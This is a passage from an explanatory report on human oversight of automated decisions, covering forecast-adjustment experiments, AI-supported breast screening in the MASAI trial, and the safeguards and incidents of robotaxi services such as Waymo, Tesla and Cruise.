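The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, with bonuses of up to $5, and the second online, with bonuses of up to 50 cents. The first also had a group that made no choice but saw every forecast and could change it freely. This group moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average.

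In the second experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised use of the model by 21 percentage points. Raising the limit to 10 percentiles added only 3 more points, which was not statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 6 points in favour of the 2-percentile limit to 12 points in favour of the 10-percentile limit. People may therefore care somewhat about the amount of control, but most of the gain came from having any at all. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, so the results don't show how little control would still increase use of the model.

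People also did not use all the control they had. They moved forecasts by about half the permitted amount when the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and by about two-thirds when it was 2. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who could overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, and 39% used all ten.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the appeal of a small amount of control wears off. The researchers assigned each person a method for ten forecasts, told them how large the errors had been and then let them choose a method for ten more. Among people who had been able to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles, 53% chose that method again, compared with 51% of those who had been able to adjust it freely. The two groups had been about equally satisfied in the first round. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust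 the model let it forecast alone, compared with 12% of those who had had no control. This last comparison is less clear because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own mistakes.

### Better forecasts without better corrections

In each of the first two experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who could not. The third experiment helps explain why. The table gives the average errors in that experiment's second round, by the method people chose.

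| Method | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |

The difference between the last two is too small to show that the adjustments helped. Most of the benefit came from persuading people to give up their own forecasts. Suppose everyone who uses the model has an error of 18.2 and everyone else has an error of 24.5. If 47% use the model, as in the second experiment's group without control, the average error is

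0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

If 70% use the algorithm, the average falls to 20.1, even though nobody has corrected a forecast. This is only an illustration, because people chose their own method and better forecasters might have chosen differently.

The limit on adjustments restricted people, who were less accurate than the model. That makes sense when the model's errors are moderate and people tend to make them worse, but it gives little protection against a large error. If the model is wrong by 40 percentiles, someone who can move its forecast by 2 can reduce the error only to 38. A company could therefore win users with a control that adds almost no safety. For example, a manager who could change each of an invoice agent's payments by up to 2% might be happier to use the agent, but would still pay at least £490 of a fraudulent £500 bill.

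Wider control helps only if people use it on the right cases. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland the same student task and let some of them change recommendations without any limit. Their changes made the forecasts less accurate. They were less likely to change a recommendation that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, and when they did change a badly wrong one, they tended to change it less. This is probably a common-cause failure, because the person and the model had the same nine facts, and both will underestimate a student who does far better than those facts suggest.

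Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. Even then, the algorithm's answer can mislead the person checking it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on judging defendants in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected participants' own judgments.

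### How well the result replicates

Several experiments have repeated the comparison between a fixed model and an adjustable one. The table includes a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some of the 2,014 participants could use a model and others could use another person's forecasts.

| Study | Forecast | People in the experiment | Chose a fixed model | Chose an adjustable model |
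|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Maths percentiles | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | Maths percentiles | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, later | Maths percentiles | 2,014 | 46% | 69% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Share prices | 157 | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Hourly bicycle rentals | 280 | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Maths percentiles | 292 | 66% | 73% |

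In every row except the first and last, adjustability adds between 21 and 25 percentage points. The gain of more than 40 points in the original laboratory experiment is probably unusually large. About a quarter to a third of people refused to use the model even when they could adjust it.

Sele and Chugunova found a much smaller gain, of 7 points, and no initial aversion. Their participants read that a model and another person were equally accurate on average, then chose between them. They could not choose to forecast without help, so some of the aversion in the other experiments may be confidence in one's own judgement. People may also want control over any adviser, human or machine. In the later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the model's.

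Two of the replications also tested alternatives to changing the answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), half of the participants saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day to predict bicycle rentals. Of those, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Letting people change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles also reduced the average error, from 128 bicycles with a fixed model to 110. People who could change the forecasts freely had an average error of 100, although the researchers had told them that the model's was only 80.

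Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, let one group choose how much weight the model gave to market sentiment, but not change its forecasts. In this group 58% used the model, compared with 44% of those with no influence and 69% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to €5. They conclude that control over the output works better than control over the input. But with just over 50 people in each group, the 11-point difference between these two kinds of control could well be due to chance. The comparison matters for product design because a settings menu controls input and is usually easier to supervise than thousands of individual corrections.

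### Discretion at work

Employees often have less choice than participants in these experiments, who could all refuse a fixed model or choose another adviser. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in May 2026 with about 2,800 employees in Germany. Being free to decide whether to use the AI most strongly influenced which systems they preferred, and they clearly rejected mandatory use. Workload and training also mattered. The quality of the AI's output, the monitoring of its use and its effects on social contact mattered less.

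As in the hospital experiments, quality may seem unimportant only because the options differed little in quality. The German employees were also judging imagined systems, and some may have liked optional AI because they did not intend to use it. In the second forecasting experiment, people were free to decide whether to use a model whose forecasts they could not change, and fewer than half chose it. Making a tool optional may reduce opposition to its introduction, but letting people change its answers leads more of them to use it.

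A small control is harder to define for an AI agent than for a forecasting model. In the adjustment experiments, each model produced one number, which a person could change slightly, but an agent's payment or email is either sent or not. The closest equivalents might be editing a draft, choosing a supplier from a short list or setting a preference before the agent starts. The forecasting results make it plausible that such choices would increase use, but a language model's errors can be harder to spot than an implausible number, so a user might feel in control and still miss them.

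### Patients and passengers

A patient usually cannot adjust a diagnosis and may never learn whether it was right. Participants in the last study of the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues were somewhat closer to the patient's position, because all 354 chose between the model and another person's forecasts instead of their own. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own work cannot fully explain the aversion. They chose the model more often than participants in the first study did. This suggests that aversion is stronger among people whom the algorithm would replace, although the comparison is between two separate experiments. Sele and Chugunova also found that two-thirds of choices favoured the model when participants could not change anything.

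People who do not make the forecasts may therefore need less control than those who do. But these participants still picked their forecaster and risked only a small bonus, whereas a patient or passenger could suffer serious harm. Someone who has little chance to compare a machine's record with a human's may also react more strongly to a single mistake.

The doctor normally controls a medical AI. The experiments suggest that more doctors would use an AI's risk scores if their hospital let them adjust the scores slightly. The experiments do not show that patients would be more willing to accept the result, and patients would rarely know how much the doctor could change the score. Respondents in the permit experiment valued the right to appeal, which is a better guide to what people want when a system makes decisions about them. An appeal can reverse the whole decision, so its popularity is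 not evidence that people would accept purely symbolic control.

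## Breast cancer screening: replacing one of two human readers

Many breast screening programmes already use a backup check called double reading. Two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, before the programme clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Programmes settle disagreements differently. In Australia, a third radiologist gives an opinion. In the Swedish region of Skåne, radiologists can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them look at it again and decide together.

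*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women screened. Reading every scan twice takes a great deal of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Programmes are therefore considering whether AI could replace one of the two readers, so that each scan would still be checked twice.

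### How the MASAI trial worked

The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It compared ordinary double reading with the following procedure:

1. After the mammogram, software called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of scans received each score.
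2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score and read the scan. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist then switched on marks that showed where the software had found something suspicious.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, with the option of a consensus meeting. They had instructions to recall anyone in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

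The trial had its own safeguards. Two radiologists read any scan that the software failed to score, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The researchers also checked the results after 80,000 women had joined, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

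| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that, for the first 80,000 women, this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

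### Why the lower rate of interval cancers is not proof

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers are new, but in retrospective studies 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so the researchers made them the trial's primary outcome.

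The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than an acceptable margin. Because AI could save work, the researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

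The same confidence interval includes 1.00, which would mean no difference, so the researchers could not claim superiority, their secondary hypothesis. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean about 32 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

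The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so probably include cancers that would have been found in a later screening round, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. They all raise sensitivity, because any detected cancer counts as a success.

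Overdiagnosis probably doesn't account for most of the extra cancers. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. Later screening rounds should show whether finding these cancers early reduces the number of advanced ones.

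### What happened to the second check

A radiologist read every scan in the trial, but most scans in the AI group had one human reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues give a breakdown for the first 40,000 women in that group. The table leaves out the 0.8% of these women's scans that the software failed to score.

| AI score | Share of scans | Radiologists | Help from the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 scans |
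|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | Score only | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Score and marks | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Score and marks | 72.3 |

Although 92% of scans went to a single radiologist, 208 of the 244 cancers found (85%) were in scans that two radiologists read. The trial removed the second reader mainly from scans with few cancers to find. It also gave the riskiest scans a third check.

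MASAI cannot separate the effects of these changes, because it had no group with one radiologist and no AI, and none in which two radiologists used AI on every scan. The marks may account for most of the benefit. If so, adding them to ordinary double reading might find even more cancers, but it would not save any work.

The machine check was weakest for scans with scores of 1 to 7. The AI didn't mark anything on them, so the radiologist learned from it only that cancer was unlikely. Radiologists found one cancer for every 5,000 of these scans, which at 50 scans an hour is one cancer per 100 hours of reading. A radiologist could stop paying attention and almost never be wrong, like the manager who approves invoices one by one.

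If the AI had cleared these scans by itself, the AI group would have needed about two-thirds fewer readings, but six of the 244 cancers would have been missed. No person would have looked at three-quarters of the women's scans.

AI support also makes a programme dependent on the software. In the trial, a second radiologist was available when the software failed to score a scan, but ordinary double reading was running at the same time. If a programme cut its staff to match the lower workload and the software then failed for a week, the remaining radiologists would have about 1.8 times as much reading to do. A bad software update could affect every scan at once, whereas a tired radiologist affects only one day's list. Lång and colleagues recommend monitoring the algorithm's performance, and planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test new versions on them.

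### Whether the radiologist and the AI miss the same cancers

Retrospective studies of the software version used in MASAI suggest that it can catch cancers that radiologists miss. The AI gave its highest score, 10, to the scans of about 45% of interval cancers, which ordinary screening had missed. Random scoring would have given a 10 to about 10% of them. The other 55% scored lower, so the AI and radiologists also miss many of the same cancers. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan, so no reader could have found them.

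The MASAI procedure could make a miss by the AI more serious. If the AI gives a cancer a score of 5, only one radiologist reads the scan, with no marks from the AI and a low score suggesting that there is nothing to find. This is a common-cause failure, in which one error weakens several safeguards. The trial's interval cancer rate suggests that such failures were not frequent enough to cancel out the benefits, but they could still account for some of the remaining interval cancers.

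The researchers chose this dependence deliberately, hoping that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". Ordinary double reading in Skåne isn't independent either, because the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how the bias can do harm. Three radiologists read old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They double-read all the scans without AI, then read them again after a six-week break with the output of a different AI system on the screen.

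| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, out of 379 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women cleared, out of 379 | 255 | 326 | 364 |

Of the 379 cancers, the radiologists missed 72 on their own and the AI missed 118. With the AI's help, the radiologists missed 95, because they found 16 cancers that they had missed before but missed 39 that they had found. If the AI and the radiologists had made their errors independently, and either could trigger a recall, they would have missed 72/379 × 118/379 of the cancers, or about 22.

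These results exaggerate the danger for ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The radiologists seem to have noticed that cancer was common in this set and recalled women more readily, while the AI's threshold had been chosen for normal screening and led them to recall fewer. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women with its help. A programme might welcome that trade-off, but it changes how cautious the readers are without adding the protection that people expect from a second check.

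Automation bias can be much stronger in other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the radiologists' experience. In another simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees chose the wrong treatment plan to follow a mistaken AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. Checking only whether a doctor reads the image correctly would miss these errors.

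MASAI provides some evidence that experienced radiologists don't always follow the AI's alarms. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it placed at extra-high risk. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-alarm rate as a sign that automation bias had done no harm, though they warned that reliance on the AI could grow over time. That rate is weak evidence about the opposite error, in which a radiologist trusts a low score and misses a cancer. The later result on interval cancers is more reassuring on that point, but only for all scans combined.

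Programmes can protect independence by hiding the AI's output until the radiologists have finished. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than the 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software and the way radiologists used it may explain the gap. If so, letting the AI influence the first reading could be worth some loss of independence, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

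### What women and the public would accept

Of the 106,106 women who came for screening in MASAI, only 172 (0.2%) opted out of the study. This is behavioural evidence of acceptance, but it's weaker than it looks because women had to ask to be left out, some may not have read the information in their invitation, and they had only a 50% chance of getting the AI. The study also assured them of at least one human reader.

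Americans seem to want a human reader involved even if the AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Asked what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Women were more likely than men to want only a human (17% to 10%).

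The question made the combination more attractive by leaving out the possibility that a human reader might delay the result or overrule a correct AI. "A combination" could also mean AI with either one radiologist or two, so the poll provides no evidence that Americans would object to losing the second reader. Like the German hospital experiment, it mainly shows that people dislike an AI that decides alone.

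An Australian choice experiment did distinguish between these designs. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people of screening age to choose between pairs of imaginary programmes. The programmes varied at random in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, and in the wait for results. Under "triage", radiologists would not see the scans that the AI considered very low-risk. This goes further than the triage in MASAI, where a human read every scan.

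| Role of the AI | Preference compared with two radiologists who see the AI's results | How much faster results would have to arrive to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one radiologist | −0.30 | 10 days |
| Triage | −0.63 | 21 days |
| Replaces both radiologists | −1.15 | 38 days |

Australian women currently wait about two weeks for their results, so no programme could deliver them 21 or 38 days sooner. Raising the AI's accuracy from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them added about 0.55 on the same scale, enough to make up for losing one radiologist but not for triage. An AI owned by an international company instead of the health department lost 0.84, more than triage did.

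Respondents were sharply divided, which these averages do not show. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no strong views on how a programme used the AI, while 42% were strongly against AI and 18% were concerned about it. Pearce and colleagues estimate that a programme that ignored these preferences could lose up to 22% of its participants, compared with the 0.2% who opted out in Sweden. Women may be less likely to skip screening than their survey answers suggest, but the Swedish trial did not test the designs that Australians disliked most.

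Many women may not notice the change unless someone tells them. Only 21% of the Australian respondents had known that two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements. A programme could therefore remove one reader without much protest, though women who learned about it later might feel misled.

Surveys in other countries mostly agree that AI should work with a radiologist, but they differ on the details. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most of the women interviewed there wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any AI. It compares them with women elsewhere:

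- In Norway, women preferred one radiologist plus AI.
- In the Netherlands and Italy, they preferred a radiologist to read first and the AI second.
- In the UK, they gave most support to AI as a reading aid or as a replacement for one reader, and least to triage.

Swedish women were the most open to AI. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, an Australian study, cites a survey in which they strongly supported even fully autonomous reading, although they trusted a doctor working with AI more. Their openness may be one reason so few women opted out of MASAI, and it makes it doubtful that women in Serbia would respond the same way.

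The evidence on age is mixed. One study cited in the same paper found more support for AI among women over 50 than among younger women. But *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports that in a breast clinic for patients with symptoms, those over 50 were more likely than those under 40 to prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

### What screening programmes use

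The Capital Region of Denmark's screening programme and some clinics in Hungary and the United States now use AI outside trials, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the Scottish GEMINI study. GEMINI tested several ways of using AI in the reading process. The next table compares the main European designs.

| Design | Where | Result compared with reading without AI |
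|---|---|---|
| AI score decides between one and two radiologists | MASAI, Sweden | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings |
| AI as second reader with one radiologist | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 4% more cancers found, 4% lower recall rate |
| AI as third reader after two radiologists | ScreenTrustCAD, and a later German study | Better than double reading in ScreenTrustCAD |
| AI-assisted reading in routine screening | Denmark | 8.2 cancers found per 1,000 instead of 7.0, about a third less reading |
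| AI support in the national programme | PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 instead of 5.7 |

The Danish and German figures come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM covered 463,094 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, but neither PRAIM nor the Danish study assigned women to AI at random. Differences between the women or the radiologists could therefore explain part of the gains.

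Professional support is also growing. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the organization's expert panel describes the 12% drop in interval cancers as non-significant but concludes that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. Institutions also have a legal reason to keep a radiologist. Lång and colleagues note that a human decision to recall meets existing medical and legal requirements, while using AI as the only reader remains legally and ethically uncertain.

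The third-reader design, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* studied in Germany, keeps both radiologists, so it is closest to what the Australian respondents liked best. But it does not ease the shortage of radiologists, and extra consensus meetings could add to their work. Programmes that need to save time have more reason to choose one radiologist plus AI, which respondents liked less but still preferred to triage or AI alone. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the same software can add a check without removing anyone.

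## Robotaxis: limited service areas, backup systems and remote staff

Robotaxi passengers can see that nobody is driving, whereas women who go for breast screening can't see how many radiologists will read their scans. Passengers can also refuse fairly easily, because an ordinary taxi is usually a few minutes away, so their choices are good evidence of behavioural acceptance. Pedestrians and other drivers don't have this choice, and regulators decide on their behalf which roads the cars may use.

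### How Waymo limits and backs up its cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Its cars drive themselves only within an operational design domain, the conditions the company designed them for. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses a definition that includes limits on geography, time of day, environment and road features. Such a limit works like the invoice agent's £50 cap, because it can prevent an accident even if the car would not have recognised the danger.

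In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where a company may run cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates rides for the public. The DMV approved a wider operating domain for Waymo in November 2025. Two months later, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that domain (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

Within the domain, each car compares what its cameras and laser sensors detect with a detailed map made in advance. Waymo's safety reports also describe a second computer that can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails, along with backup braking, steering and power. Airliners also duplicate critical parts in case one fails. Backup brakes don't help, however, if the software fails to recognize that the car needs to brake.

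A car that cannot continue safely should pull over or stop. If the situation is only unclear, the car can request help from a person. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer these requests. These staff are closest to consultants on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, because they advise and the car acts. A small team can support a large fleet as long as few cars need help at once.

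Restricting where robotaxis can drive can make the service worse. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) compared rides from downtown San Antonio to the airport. Waymo did not use freeways in the city, and its ride took 31 minutes, while the drive usually takes about 15 in light traffic. The Waymo cost about $24, the same as Uber and $3 more than Lyft. Most of the people the reporters met at the airport would choose a car with a driver if it was faster and cost the same. Some people who turn down a robotaxi may therefore be objecting to the slower route rather than the lack of a driver.

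### Where Tesla has removed its monitors

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes on most roads while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. The system has a wide scope, and its human backup is susceptible to automation bias. Tesla's robotaxi service instead operates in small zones and, in some cities, has nobody in the car to supervise.

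| Tesla service | Where it drives | Human supervision in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Most roads | The owner |
| Robotaxi, San Francisco Bay Area | Part of the area | A safety driver in every car |
| Robotaxi, Austin and Dallas | Zones within each city | None in many or all cars by late 2026 |
| Cybercab, Austin and Dallas | Zones within each city | None, and no steering wheel or pedals |

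When Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car as a monitor. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the fleet appeared to have stopped using monitors. Tesla has run unsupervised cars in Dallas since April 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

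Tesla keeps safety drivers in the Bay Area because California's rules require them, so regulators seem to have more influence than passengers on whether a human rides along. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays a report by the electric-vehicle site Electrek, also describes zones that cover only parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoid highways. Tesla limits its service area even where safety drivers are not required, probably because its software is not ready to drive unsupervised everywhere.

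By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision. Human drivers would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for its own comparison, so even a record with no such crashes could not yet show that the cars are safer than people. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its Austin launch (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

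### The crash that ended Cruise's service

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), competed with Waymo in San Francisco until October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

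The routine meant to leave the car in a safe place therefore caused part of the harm. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but not when someone is under the car. A remote adviser could not have prevented that harm, because the car did not request guidance before moving.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the car's first stop, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video.

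Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they had also failed to mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

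Cruise concealed the worst part of the crash, so the effects of the crash and the concealment are hard to separate. The timing suggests that the concealment mattered a great deal, because the DMV let Cruise continue for three weeks after the collision, then acted once it had seen the rest of the footage. Cruise later agreed to penalties of $112,500 in California, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case, all for what it had told or failed to tell the authorities.

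Regulators were more lenient after a later collision. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo kept operating in California. This is only weak evidence that honesty was the reason, because the Waymo car, unlike Cruise's, did not drag anyone, and Cruise had already agreed in August 2023 to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

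The dragging would probably have led to some restriction even if Cruise had disclosed it on the first day. The concealment probably turned that into a complete suspension and made it harder for Cruise to return. The concealment explains less of what happened later. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. By then Cruise had resumed supervised driving in other states, so regulators had not permanently barred it. These official decisions don't show how the public divided the blame.

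### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote staff were a weak point on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped in traffic. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking other robotaxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage, and that a spike in these requests had created a backlog. The company, which had little reason to invent the problem, said the delays contributed to congestion in some cases.

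It is less clear how much they contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection gets no answer, however many staff are on duty. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the number of requests depends partly on the software, which controls when a car sends one.

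Backlogs of this kind can appear suddenly, even when a team has four times the capacity it normally needs. In a hypothetical example, 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 10 requests a minute, hardly any wait. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. A real queue would grow more slowly once many cars had stopped.

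One power cut thus made many cars need help at once and weakened the system for helping them, which is a common-cause failure. Stopping also works differently as a safeguard for a fleet, because one stationary car is a nuisance but a hundred can block an ambulance or each other. Stanford CIS criticised treating each automated vehicle as independent, because clearing a jam may require moving certain cars first.

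During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later updated the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power outages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025), the update was meant to let the cars act more decisively and pull over without overwhelming the remote staff.

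In the invented example, halving the share of signals at which cars ask for help would cut the requests to 30 a minute and remove the queue. Without that change, Waymo would need 50% more staff to keep up. But fewer requests would also mean fewer human checks. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argued after the outage that regulators need rules on how companies use remote operation.

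### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police crash records and are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. All rates in the table are per million miles and include crashes regardless of fault.

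| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car (or the human driver's) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get one in time. A few such cases could noticeably change the percentage, but not the conclusion that serious crashes have been rare.

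Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police and raises the human rate in the second row to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction also varied by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate in San Francisco was almost three times as high as in Los Angeles.

Waymo designed this analysis and has an interest in the result, but the analysis uses crash reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the work. The reduction in injuries is so large that some of it would remain even if any one of these doubts were justified. However, the figures apply to the whole service, including its maps, limits and remote staff, so they cannot show how much each safeguard contributes.

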